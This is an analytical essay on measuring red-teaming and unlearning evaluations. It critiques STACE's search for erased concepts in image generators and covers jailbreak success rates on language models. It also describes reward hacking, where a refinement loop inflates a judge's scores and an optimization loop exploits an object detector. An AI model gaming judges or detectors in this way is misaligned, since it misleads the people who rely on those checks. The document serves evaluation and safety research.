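| 5% | 40% | 8.6% | 99% |

With a false positive rate of 5%, 40% of hypotheses would appear to succeed against a perfectly erased model. STACE's published success rate against MACE is 34%, so false positives could in principle account for all of it.

The published results contain some evidence against an error rate that high. STACE never recovered Mickey Mouse or Superman after erasure with UCE, although all 20 programs ran, so the detector checked about 200 images and flagged none. If those images were independent, its false positive rate on them was probably below 1.5%. This evidence covers only two characters, and the rate could be higher for styles, which have less clear boundaries, or for other erasure methods, which produce different images.

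False positives affect success per image much less, because a false positive rate of 2% can add at most two percentage points to it. The multiplication mainly affects success per hypothesis and the earliest successful round.

False positives also make up a larger share of the hits when erasure works well. If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, 82% of its flags are correct when 20% of the images contain the target, but only 15% are correct when 1% of the images contain it.

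*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures this problem for attacks on language models. The researchers collected responses to harmful requests, kept those that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. One attack, Best-of-N, randomly changes a request and tries again, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful.

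Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. That probably understates their general accuracy, because the sample left out everything the first judge had passed as harmless, including refusals that are easy to judge. But a search's reported discoveries are the flagged cases, so accuracy on those matters most here.

Even with a perfect detector, a comparison can be unfair if one method gets more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on a language model and 31% for another. The first attack got 392 responses per request and the second got one. An attack that works only 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

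They also repeated each original request 50 times, and Llama 2 7B gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for a single response and 88% for its best specialized attack. Most of the sophistication in such attacks may therefore add little beyond extra tries. A similar baseline for concept erasure would be to generate 100 images from one reasonable indirect prompt.

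### How a loop comes to exploit the detector

When a search uses feedback from earlier rounds, false positives can also misdirect it. If the detector mistakes a generic comic-book hero for Superman, STACE's summary of the round records a success, which may lead the proposer to try other generic heroes.

Suppose the proposer can choose among ten kinds of hypothesis. Nine have a false positive rate of 1%, but the tenth, which produces men in red capes, has a rate of 30%. A tester who labels a random sample from all ten kinds will measure a false positive rate of about 4%. Once the loop concentrates on red capes, the rate on its new images approaches 30%. Correcting the new results using the original 4% would remove only a small part of the error.

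*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a loop that edited essays. One copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote each essay over five rounds, using scores and comments from a second copy. The second copy's scores rose well above human readers' ratings, which fell in the last round. A third copy scored the essays one at a time and had no influence on the edits, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings.

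The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and it was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the history. STACE is partly protected because its proposer is a version of Grok and its detector is a version of Qwen, and they are less likely to share a misunderstanding than two copies of one model. But the proposer can still learn which images Qwen accepts.

Image detectors have weaknesses that a search could exploit. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro to score well on several automatic scoring models. One was Grounding DINO, the object detector that M-ErasureBench uses. The scores rose, but the images had duplicated limbs and physically impossible objects. Combining Grounding DINO with a model of human preferences only partly helped.

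The researchers then showed the judges 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one distorted image. Grounding DINO gave the clean image a higher score in 46 pairs, a lower score in 13, and the same score in the other 143. A tie can be correct for an object detector, because a bent tennis racket is still a tennis racket. It becomes a problem when the distortion has removed whatever made the object recognizable, as can happen in images from an erased model.

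*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example with a different score. The prompt described only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. A generator trained to maximize a human-preference score added a person, and the image still scored highly.

These image generators went through much more optimization than STACE's ten rounds. Hong and colleagues trained their generator for about 3,000 steps, changing its weights. So there is good evidence that optimization loops can exploit detectors, but no direct evidence that STACE did. The missing results for each round would help settle this, especially with a second detector for comparison.

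### Errors in STACE's published results

Several of STACE's published figures are inconsistent with each other. I compared the averages with the results for individual concepts, and the success rates with the execution rates.

| Case | Published figures | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, average success per image | 45.9% | The ten concepts average 48.9% |
| SalUn, average earliest successful round | 1.5 | The ten concepts average 1.3 |
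| ESD-200, Van Gogh's style | 90% of images, 70% of hypotheses | Success per image is too high |
| ESD-200, bird | 92% of images, 90% of hypotheses | Success per image is too high |
| ESD-500, dog | 50% succeeded, 30% executed | More successes than executions |
| ESD-100, Van Gogh's style | 80% succeeded, 60% executed | More successes than executions |
| ESD-100, bird | 90% succeeded, 80% executed | More successes than executions |
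| MACE, Van Gogh's style | 60% succeeded, 50% executed | More successes than executions |

Correcting the Ring-A-Bell average to match the ten individual figures cuts STACE's lead from 5.2 percentage points to 2.2. But the mistake could instead be in one of those figures, in which case the printed average might be right.

When every hypothesis in a run has the same number of images, the success rate per image can't exceed the success rate per hypothesis. If three of ten hypotheses produce no hits, at least 30 of the 100 images are misses, so the success rate per image is at most 70%. Leaving out programs that failed to run doesn't solve the problem for Van Gogh. Eight programs ran and seven hypotheses succeeded, so at most 70 of 80 images, or 87.5%, could have been hits.

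One possible explanation is that the programs made different numbers of images. STACE's instructions to its coding agent specify exactly ten images in one place and at least ten in another. If the successful programs made more images than the others, the success rate per image could exceed the success rate per hypothesis.

The two figures could also come from separate runs. If so, at least nine hypotheses must have succeeded in the Van Gogh run behind the main comparison, compared with seven in the other run. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, but figures from separate runs should not be combined to work out how many hits each hypothesis produced.

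A difference in counting could also explain the execution rates. The coding agent has instructions to save intermediate results, and programs have a time limit, 15 minutes by default. If a program produced six images and then timed out, STACE might record a failed execution but still find the target in one of the images. If so, the execution rate measures the share of programs that finished, and some of the unfinished ones were useful tests.

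The average earliest round depends on how many rounds the search runs, because a concept that STACE never recovers counts as 11. If the search had run for 20 rounds and the same two concepts were still unrecovered, UCE's average would have risen from 3.0 to 5.0. It would be clearer to report that STACE recovered eight concepts for UCE, with an average of 1.0 among them, and nine for MACE, with an average of about 2.6.

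The comparison of small, default and large language models seems to use a different rule. Its averages for the earliest successful round include 1.33 and 2.25, which can't both be averages over the same number of concepts if there were at most ten. Perhaps Xue and colleagues left out the concepts that each version failed to recover. If so, a version that fails on all the difficult concepts could look faster than one that eventually recovers them.

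### Crashes, missing comparisons and repeated images

The next table shows how much crashed programs could have lowered STACE's success rates. The middle column divides the success rate by the execution rate, assuming that only completed programs succeeded. The last column assumes that every incomplete program would have recovered the target, which gives the highest possible rate.

| Erasure method | Success over all rounds | Success over completed rounds | Highest possible success |
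|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-200 | 68% | 74% | 76% |
| ESD-500 | 39% | 55% | 66% |
| UCE | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| SalUn | 50% | 53% | 56% |
| MACE | 34% | 47% | 60% |

When only completed rounds are counted, MACE still has the lowest rate, but its lead over SalUn shrinks from 16 points to 6, and the fall from ESD-200 to ESD-500 shrinks from 29 points to 19. Stronger erasure probably did make the concepts harder to recover, but crashes could account for about a third of the apparent effect. These adjusted rates are approximate, because some incomplete programs may have succeeded, and the ideas behind the crashed programs may have been better or worse than the rest.

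STACE also tells its agents not to load the original model or compare the erased model with it. This is a sensible precaution, because a program with access to both could accidentally save the original model's picture of Superman as evidence against the erased one. But without the original model's result, a rate of 20% for Superman could mean that erasure suppressed most of the pictures or none of them.

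*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) supports making this comparison. It reports that a detector can identify a shift towards photorealism more reliably when it also sees the unmodified model's image for the same prompt. After STACE finishes, a tester could make a similar comparison by running each saved program on the original model in a separate process.

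The images also provide less information than their number suggests, for the same reason that similar prompts do. The coding instructions ask for up to three images per prompt, so ten images may come from only four prompts, and all ten use the same strategy. If images from the same hypothesis have a correlation of 0.5, 100 images, ten from each hypothesis, provide only about as much information as 18 independent ones.

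For Mickey Mouse, the detector flagged 20% of STACE's 100 images. The standard error is 4 points if all the images are treated as independent, but more than 9 points if images from the same hypothesis have a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics library for language model tests, cites Miller's finding that properly accounting for grouping can make standard errors more than three times as large. With groups of ten, that would require a correlation of about 0.9, which is quite possible if a hypothesis tends to work on nearly all of its images or on none.

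False positives can also be correlated. If the detector mistakes every man in a red cape for Superman, it may flag all ten images from one hypothesis and none from the next. Requiring two or three hits would guard well against isolated mistakes, but not against repeated ones like these.

These problems make STACE's comparison of debate settings hard to interpret. Even if all the hypotheses were independent, the five-point gain from two rounds of debate would have a standard error of almost 7 points. Xue and colleagues would need about 1,400 hypotheses per setting to detect a real five-point difference reliably. A test of that size looks affordable. At their estimate of $0.081 per round, language model fees would be about $115 per setting, though image generation would cost extra.

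A real improvement from debate might also come from fewer crashes rather than better ideas, since the critic assesses whether STACE's tools can carry out a hypothesis. Execution rates for each debate setting would help to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence for debate is stronger in a different task. Xue and colleagues also used STACE to get prohibited content from three language models, with 50 attempts for each model and topic. On average, 5.6% of attempts succeeded when STACE had neither research papers nor debate, 6.9% with papers alone, and 19.3% with both. The increase from adding debate is too large to dismiss as sampling noise, although it too depends on an automatic judge. I think debate may well help in some searches, but its benefit for testing concept erasure is unproven.

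### Better ways to run and report a search

The simplest improvement is to measure a failure on different images from the ones used to find it. Suppose ten hypotheses each produce Mickey in 10% of images, and each is tested on ten images. In about half of all runs, the best-looking hypothesis will show him in at least three of its ten, an apparent rate of 30% or more. The tester should save the program, generate a new set of images with fresh seeds, and base the reported rate on those images. The tester can also run the same seeds on the original model. STACE takes its seeds from a small fixed list, which makes runs easier to repeat but doesn't show whether a failure occurs with other starting noise.

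Fresh seeds won't expose a consistent weakness in the detector, so the tester needs a second detector whose results are never shown to the agents. If the first detector's hits increase from round to round while the second's don't, the loop is probably exploiting the first. The second detector is much like the separate judge that stayed close to human ratings in the essay experiment.

The second detector should be a different kind of program if possible, because similar judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, accuracy would have stayed about the same.

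Comparisons between search methods also need equal budgets for images and other resources. STACE, for example, could make up to five attempts to repair a program. A fair comparison should hold such resources and the number of different prompts constant, or report them separately. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy for each model and attack, since two attacks with the same true success rate can trigger different numbers of false positives.

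We can use the published results to estimate a rough interval for STACE's lead that accounts for images being grouped by concept. We calculate the lead for each of the ten concepts and see how much those leads vary, rather than treating every image as independent.

| STACE compared with | Average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 2.2 points | −14 to 18 |
| Coreference prompts | 13.6 points | −4 to 32 |
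| GPT-5 prompts | 38.5 points | 18 to 59 |

If the ten concepts are typical of others a developer might erase, STACE is clearly better than GPT-5's one-shot prompts. Its average advantage over Ring-A-Bell could easily be zero or negative. STACE did better on styles and characters, so it may help with particular kinds of target, but five concepts are too few to be sure.

A confidence interval can still be centred on the wrong number if the judge is biased. In experiments with language model judges, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge was substantially biased. Generating more images would only narrow the intervals around the biased result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that a corrected interval must account for uncertainty from both the test and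 the judge's estimated error rates.

An agent that can stop testing at any time needs a further adjustment. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) presents POPPER, in which agents propose one test after another and combine the evidence using **e-values**. An e-value works like the payoff from a bet that makes no profit on average if there is nothing to find. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests and can stop as soon as the product reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

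For a detector with a false positive rate of at most 2%, a tester could multiply the total by 10 for each flagged image and by about 0.82 for each unflagged one. Clean images then don't raise the total on average. Starting from 1, two flagged images in ten give a total just under 20, and three give about 240. But this method requires the 2% limit to hold in every round, whatever happened earlier. A loop that has learned to produce false positives breaks that condition, so e-values account for repeated testing but not for an exploited detector.

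Someone therefore has to look at the images. STACE's main comparison produced about 1,000 images over ten concepts, and one person spending ten seconds on each could inspect them all in under three hours. A reader could also use the program logs to sort the results by cause, since a round may fail for reasons that have little to do with erasure.

| What the reader finds | Detector's result | Likely cause | How to count it |
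|---|---|---|---|
| Superman in a new scene | Hit | The model can still draw him | Erasure failure |
| A generic hero in a red cape | Hit | Detector mistake | False positive |
| Superman's layout drawn into the latent by the program | Hit | The input may have supplied the target | Separate category |
| A distorted but recognizable Superman | No hit | Detector mistake | Missed failure |
| No images, only an error message | No result | Program crash | Incomplete test |
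| No Superman from the original model either | No hit | Weak hypothesis | Uninformative test |
| Superman from the original model only | No hit | Erasure blocked this hypothesis | Successful resistance |

The case in the third row could realistically happen because the coding instructions allow programs to manipulate latents and mention overlays as something they may combine. Whether such a picture counts as a failure depends on what users of the model can do.

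If there are too many images to inspect them all, the sample has to be random, with a known chance of choosing each image. Suppose a search produces 20 flagged images and 80 unflagged ones. A reader inspects all 20 flagged images and finds that 14 show the target, then inspects a random 20 of the unflagged images and finds one that the detector missed. Each image in the random sample represents four unflagged images, so the estimate is 14 + 4, or 18 images with the target. Spreading the sample over all ten hypotheses would be better than inspecting many near-copies from one.

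The tester also has to repeat this for each search method. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on what an agent did, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. It recommends random audits with known probabilities, and reporting a range of possible ranks when the evidence doesn't support a single order. The researchers have not yet tried their full procedure on real agent evaluations with live judges.

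Human labelers make mistakes too, especially about styles. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if a tester treats imperfect human labels as the truth, the judge's measured sensitivity is its agreement with the labelers. The tester can use the human error rates to correct this, provided that the labelers and the judge make independent mistakes given the true answer. That assumption is doubtful for an image whose style is borderline Van Gogh, since the same swirling sky might mislead both.

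## Checking an evaluation against known answers

Human labels can show whether a detector classified an image correctly, but not whether the whole test gives the right result for a model. Checking that requires controls, which are models for which the right answer is known from how they were made. The tester runs the same prompts, detector and score on the controls and compares the results with the known answers.

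### Three controls

A **positive control** is a model that has the concept, and a **negative control** is one that lacks it. For erased image generators, the useful controls are the original model, a model that never saw the concept in training, and an erased model with the concept put back, for example by training it on pictures of the concept.

| Control | Expected result | What the opposite result could mean |
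|---|---|---|
| Original model | The target appears often | The prompts are too weak, the detector misses the target, or the model never drew it well |
| Never-trained model | The target hardly appears | The detector reports it falsely, the input supplies it, or the model builds it from parts |
| Erased model with the concept put back | The target appears often | The test misses the target in altered models, or the tester didn't really restore it |

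A test needs both positive and negative controls, because a detector that always returns the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", passes every control of one kind.

The original model is the easiest control to use, but a detector that works on its clean pictures may do worse on an erased model's distorted ones. A model that went through the same erasure and then had the concept put back is more likely to produce pictures with the same distortions. If the test can't detect the restored concept, such as Mickey Mouse, in those pictures, a low detection rate on the erased model is weak evidence that the concept is gone.

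### How researchers test removal in language models

Researchers who remove knowledge from language models have gone furthest with such checks, because they can easily make the controls. Many of them use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model has no information about these authors until researchers train it on the set. They then use an unlearning method to remove what the model learned about some of the authors. To test the result, they ask about those authors in the original wording and in paraphrases, and compare the answers with those of a **retain model**, which was trained only on the other authors. They may also test for **relearning** by briefly training the unlearned model on some text to see whether the removed knowledge returns.

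Relearning can bring back knowledge that questions don't elicit. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a model's score on the removed material from 78.90 to 0.00. Paraphrased questions raised it only to 0.03, while relearning raised it to 78.21. Such a jump could mean that the model had kept the knowledge or that the training taught it again, depending on what the relearning text contained.

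### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used models with a known state to test 12 metrics, which they call a meta-evaluation. They trained 60 versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. Half had learned the facts in 400 of TOFU's question-answer pairs, and half had not. All 60 learned the remaining 90% of TOFU. The two halves differed in what else they saw:

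| Models with the knowledge | Models without it |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing more |
| The same facts in paraphrased answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies written from the answers | Biographies of random celebrities |

For each of these six versions, the researchers used five learning rates and saved the model after 5 and after 10 passes through the data. This variety makes the models harder to score correctly. A metric based only on exact wording will miss facts that a model learned from a biography. If the metric rewards the style of an answer, it will also give high scores to a model that learned wrong answers in that style.

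They scored **faithfulness** as the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Ignoring ties, this is the chance that a metric $m$ gives a higher score to a random model with the knowledge, $f_+$, than to a random model without it, $f_-$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = P\big(m(f_+) > m(f_-)\big)$$

A metric's faithfulness is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. With 30 models in each group there are 900 pairs, so a metric with a faithfulness of 0.79 puts about 189 of them in the wrong order.

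For **robustness**, they took roughly 400 models from eight unlearning methods and changed them in two ways. Quantization stores the weights with less precision and adds no knowledge, so if a metric's score rises afterwards, the metric had probably missed something. Relearning on the removed data would teach any model, so they compared the unlearned model with a retain model that got the same training:

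$$Q = \min\left(\frac{\text{score before quantization}}{\text{score after quantization}},\,1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retain model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\,1\right)$$

If relearning raises the retain model's score by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, $R$ is 0.5. (The paper's text swaps the labels for "before" and "after". Taken literally, its formula would give $Q$ its maximum value for a metric whose score doubled after quantization, which contradicts the paper's explanation of its plots.) The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, where robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$.

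The table shows six of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | $Q$ | $R$ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | How little of the answer the model needs to complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact Memorization | Share of the answer's tokens the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | Preference for a true answer over a false one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
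| Paraphrased Probability | Probability of a reworded true answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K | Whether the text looks like training data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction Strength came first overall and Truth Ratio was the most faithful, but the small gaps in faithfulness may be noise. Even with 60 independent models, an AUC of 0.92 would have a standard error of about 0.04, and these models aren't independent, since many are pairs of snapshots from the same training run. The gap between Extraction Strength and ROUGE is more convincing.

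Only the faithfulness test checks metrics against known answers. Nobody knows how much knowledge the 400 unlearned models still had, so robustness is inferred from how they behaved later. Each metric was also tested on a different group of models, because the researchers kept only those that scored as successfully unlearned on that metric. And a metric can be robust because it responds to very little. Dorna and colleagues point out that a metric that always gave the same number would be perfectly robust but uninformative.

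*Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the exercise on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both images and text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, came first of 13 metrics, with an overall score of 0.950. Neither study tested the other's top-ranked metric, so the two results don't conflict. But the studies disagree on how to rank the seven metrics they share for faithfulness, with a Spearman correlation of about −0.3. Truth Ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.81, while ROUGE rose from 0.79 to 0.87. A tester therefore can't assume that the best metric for one kind of model works on another.

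### When the right answer gets a bad score

The retain model can also be used to check rankings, since it shows how a successfully unlearned model should score. On a scale where 1 means complete forgetting, OpenUnlearning's retain model scores only 0.31. It never learned the removed facts, but it can still guess some words of an answer. An unlearning method called GradDiff scores 0.97, which means the model it produces is much worse at guessing the answers than one that never learned the facts.

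The harmonic mean of the scores for forgetting and general usefulness is 0.87 for GradDiff and 0.47 for the retain model. The retain model is the correct outcome, yet it ranks far below GradDiff, which behaves strangely on the removed topics. Dorna and colleagues' main ranking adds privacy scores that measure closeness to the retain model. With these included, GradDiff drops from first to last.

Open-MMUnlearning's comparison of methods has a more serious problem, because its combined forgetting score barely separates the model that still has all the knowledge (0.687) from the retain model (0.696). Several of the individual metrics separate such models well, but the average also includes two kinds of quiz accuracy with a faithfulness of only about 0.6. The model with nothing removed has a higher overall score (0.622) than three of the ten unlearning methods, and the retain model (0.638) has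 a lower one than three others. The overall score is therefore a poor way to compare the methods, though they may well differ in useful ways.

### What a benchmark can miss

Before either meta-evaluation, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that unlearning benchmarks were weak measures of progress. One of their examples was a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of a removed author and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. The filter correctly handled at least 99.7% of the questions about removed authors and all of the other questions. The model behind it retained all its knowledge, so it was effectively a positive control, but the benchmark passed it as clean.

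Another test combined two questions in one prompt, one about a removed author and one about a retained author. A retain model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. One unlearned model refused to answer either, and another, which relied on a classifier to spot forbidden questions, answered both correctly. Asking the questions in separate prompts had not revealed either problem.

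A third experiment used the original model as the control. Thaker and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material that RMU, an unlearning method, had removed. The unlearned model's accuracy fell by about 28%, while the original model's generally rose, so the new option had not made the questions inherently harder.

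Later work answered part of this criticism. *BLUR* (2025) introduces a benchmark of questions that mix removed and retained material, and OpenUnlearning tests with paraphrased questions as well as known-state models. But OpenUnlearning still relies on TOFU for its meta-evaluation, and acknowledges that such set-ups may not reflect how models really acquire knowledge. Facts learned in a short final round of training may be easier to remove, or to detect, than facts that appeared thousands of times across the web.

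### Did the knowledge return, or did the test teach it?

Relearning may supply the knowledge it is meant to test for, just as a probe may supply an image concept. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) and BLUR guard against this by leaving the answers out of the relearning text. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, retrained it on two of the topics, and asked about the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 training steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so little came back beyond what the retraining had supplied.

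Leaving out the answers isn't always enough. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy on held-out questions about other invented authors rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have been remembering the answers. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, and a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for returning knowledge.

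Feng and colleagues' evidence about prompts is less convincing. They calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers that an earlier attack recovered on a biology test. But the attackers tuned their prompt on fewer than ten examples, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to more than a thousand other questions. In Feng and colleagues' own experiment, a tuned prompt raised an ordinary Llama model's score on the biology test from 39.9% to 53.8%. That model had presumably learned some biology already, so the prompt may have drawn out knowledge instead of adding it. Phi-1.5 is the better control because it had not been trained on the authors it was tested on.

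The most useful comparison is to apply the same relearning to a retain model, which is retrained without the removed content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this comparison to define the problem. Harmless training shouldn't bring the removed content back in a retrained model, but it often does in an unlearned one. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resisted relearning better than three older methods, though not as well as retraining.

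### Why image models rarely have a negative control

Close equivalents are scarce for image models. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), describes work on diffusion models in which researchers use retraining without the unwanted data as the gold standard, but they remove particular training images rather than whole concepts. The nearest match for concepts is *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which compares image generators trained with and without pictures of children. The researchers gave both models the same plain prompts, 50 times each, with matching seeds. They were testing data filtering as a safeguard, so they didn't use the pair to check an erasure test.

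Their results are still useful because filtering also changed related concepts. They suggest, for example, that pictures of mothers changed because the remaining training images of mothers contained fewer children. Some change in related concepts may therefore be a normal result of never learning the target. A tester who compares an erased model only with the original would count all of that change as damage.

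The main obstacle to training models without a given concept is the compute required. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, so training ten models, each without one of STACE's ten concepts, would take 1.5 million. By comparison, Dorna and colleagues report that experiments with their small TOFU model take 15 minutes. The original training images may also be unavailable, and filtering them by caption will miss a Mickey Mouse T-shirt in a holiday photo if the caption doesn't mention it.

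A tester could follow TOFU by inventing a cartoon character, training a copy of Stable Diffusion on pictures of it, and then erasing the character from that copy. The original Stable Diffusion would serve as the never-trained model. UnlearnCanvas already trains a model on its own styles, so leaving one style out would be another easy way to get a never-trained model, provided the base model didn't already know that style. As with TOFU, success in erasing a recently taught character might not carry over to Mickey Mouse, who appeared in many contexts in the model's main training data.

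Even a model that was never trained on the target may sometimes produce it. If the target is Mickey Mouse, for example, the model has still learned to draw mice, round ears, red shorts and white gloves from other images, and an indirect prompt can combine them. Styles can also emerge without examples. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) describes models that developed painting styles without training on any human art, although these were new styles rather than a particular artist's.

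*Opt-In Art* (2024) gives a stronger warning about using relearning to test image models. It trained a generator only on photographs, then added a small adapter trained on a few works by one artist. In user studies and automatic tests, the result imitated artists about as well as models trained on huge collections that include art. So quickly regaining Van Gogh's style from a few paintings doesn't by itself show that an erased model had kept it. The tester also has to know how quickly a model that never had the style would learn it.

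### Reading a control table

Suppose a tester erases Mickey Mouse and can run all three controls. The tester fits the word vector separately to each model. The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of 500 images in which the detector finds him.

| Model | Direct prompts | Indirect prompts | Misspelled name | Learned word vector | Direct prompts after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
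| Original | 86% | 60% | 70% | 91% | 92% |
| Never trained | 1% | 6% | 1% | 48% | 50% |
| Erased | 3% | 20% | 2% | 52% | 75% |
| Erased, then put back | 84% | 57% | 6% | 90% | 91% |

The direct prompts work as a test, since they elicit Mickey from both models that have the concept and hardly ever from the one that doesn't. The erased model's results are close to the never-trained one's, so the erasure looks good on these prompts.

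The baseline for indirect prompts is the never-trained model's 6%, not zero. Those 30 images could be detector mistakes or Mickeys that the model assembled from the description, and someone would have to look at them to tell. The erased model's rate is 14 points higher, a gap far too large to be chance if the images are reasonably independent, so the erased model has probably kept some of what it learned about Mickey.

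The 2% for misspelled names is not yet reassuring, because the test also misses Mickey in the model where the tester restored him. The tester may have used only the correct spelling to restore him, so that "Micky Moose" still doesn't produce him. In that case the control is faulty, not the test. The tester should restore him with more varied captions and repeat the test before relying on the 2%.

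The learned word vector gets 52% from the erased model and 48% from a model never trained on the person, so most of the result seems to come from the vector. Without that comparison, the 52% would look like a severe failure of erasure. The 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test can't show whether the erased model retains anything about him.

Brief retraining raises the never-trained model's rate on direct prompts by 49 points and the erased model's by 72. With direct prompts as the metric, OpenUnlearning's formula would give $R = 49/72$, or about 0.68. Before retraining, direct prompts made the erased model look almost like one that had never learned Mickey, yet it learned him noticeably faster.

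One never-trained model is a single training run, and another run might have given 35% or 60% after the same retraining. Dorna and colleagues could use 30 models without the knowledge because their models were small. With only one, the tester can be fairly confident about the gap on indirect prompts but should be less confident about the gap after retraining, which may depend heavily on the run.
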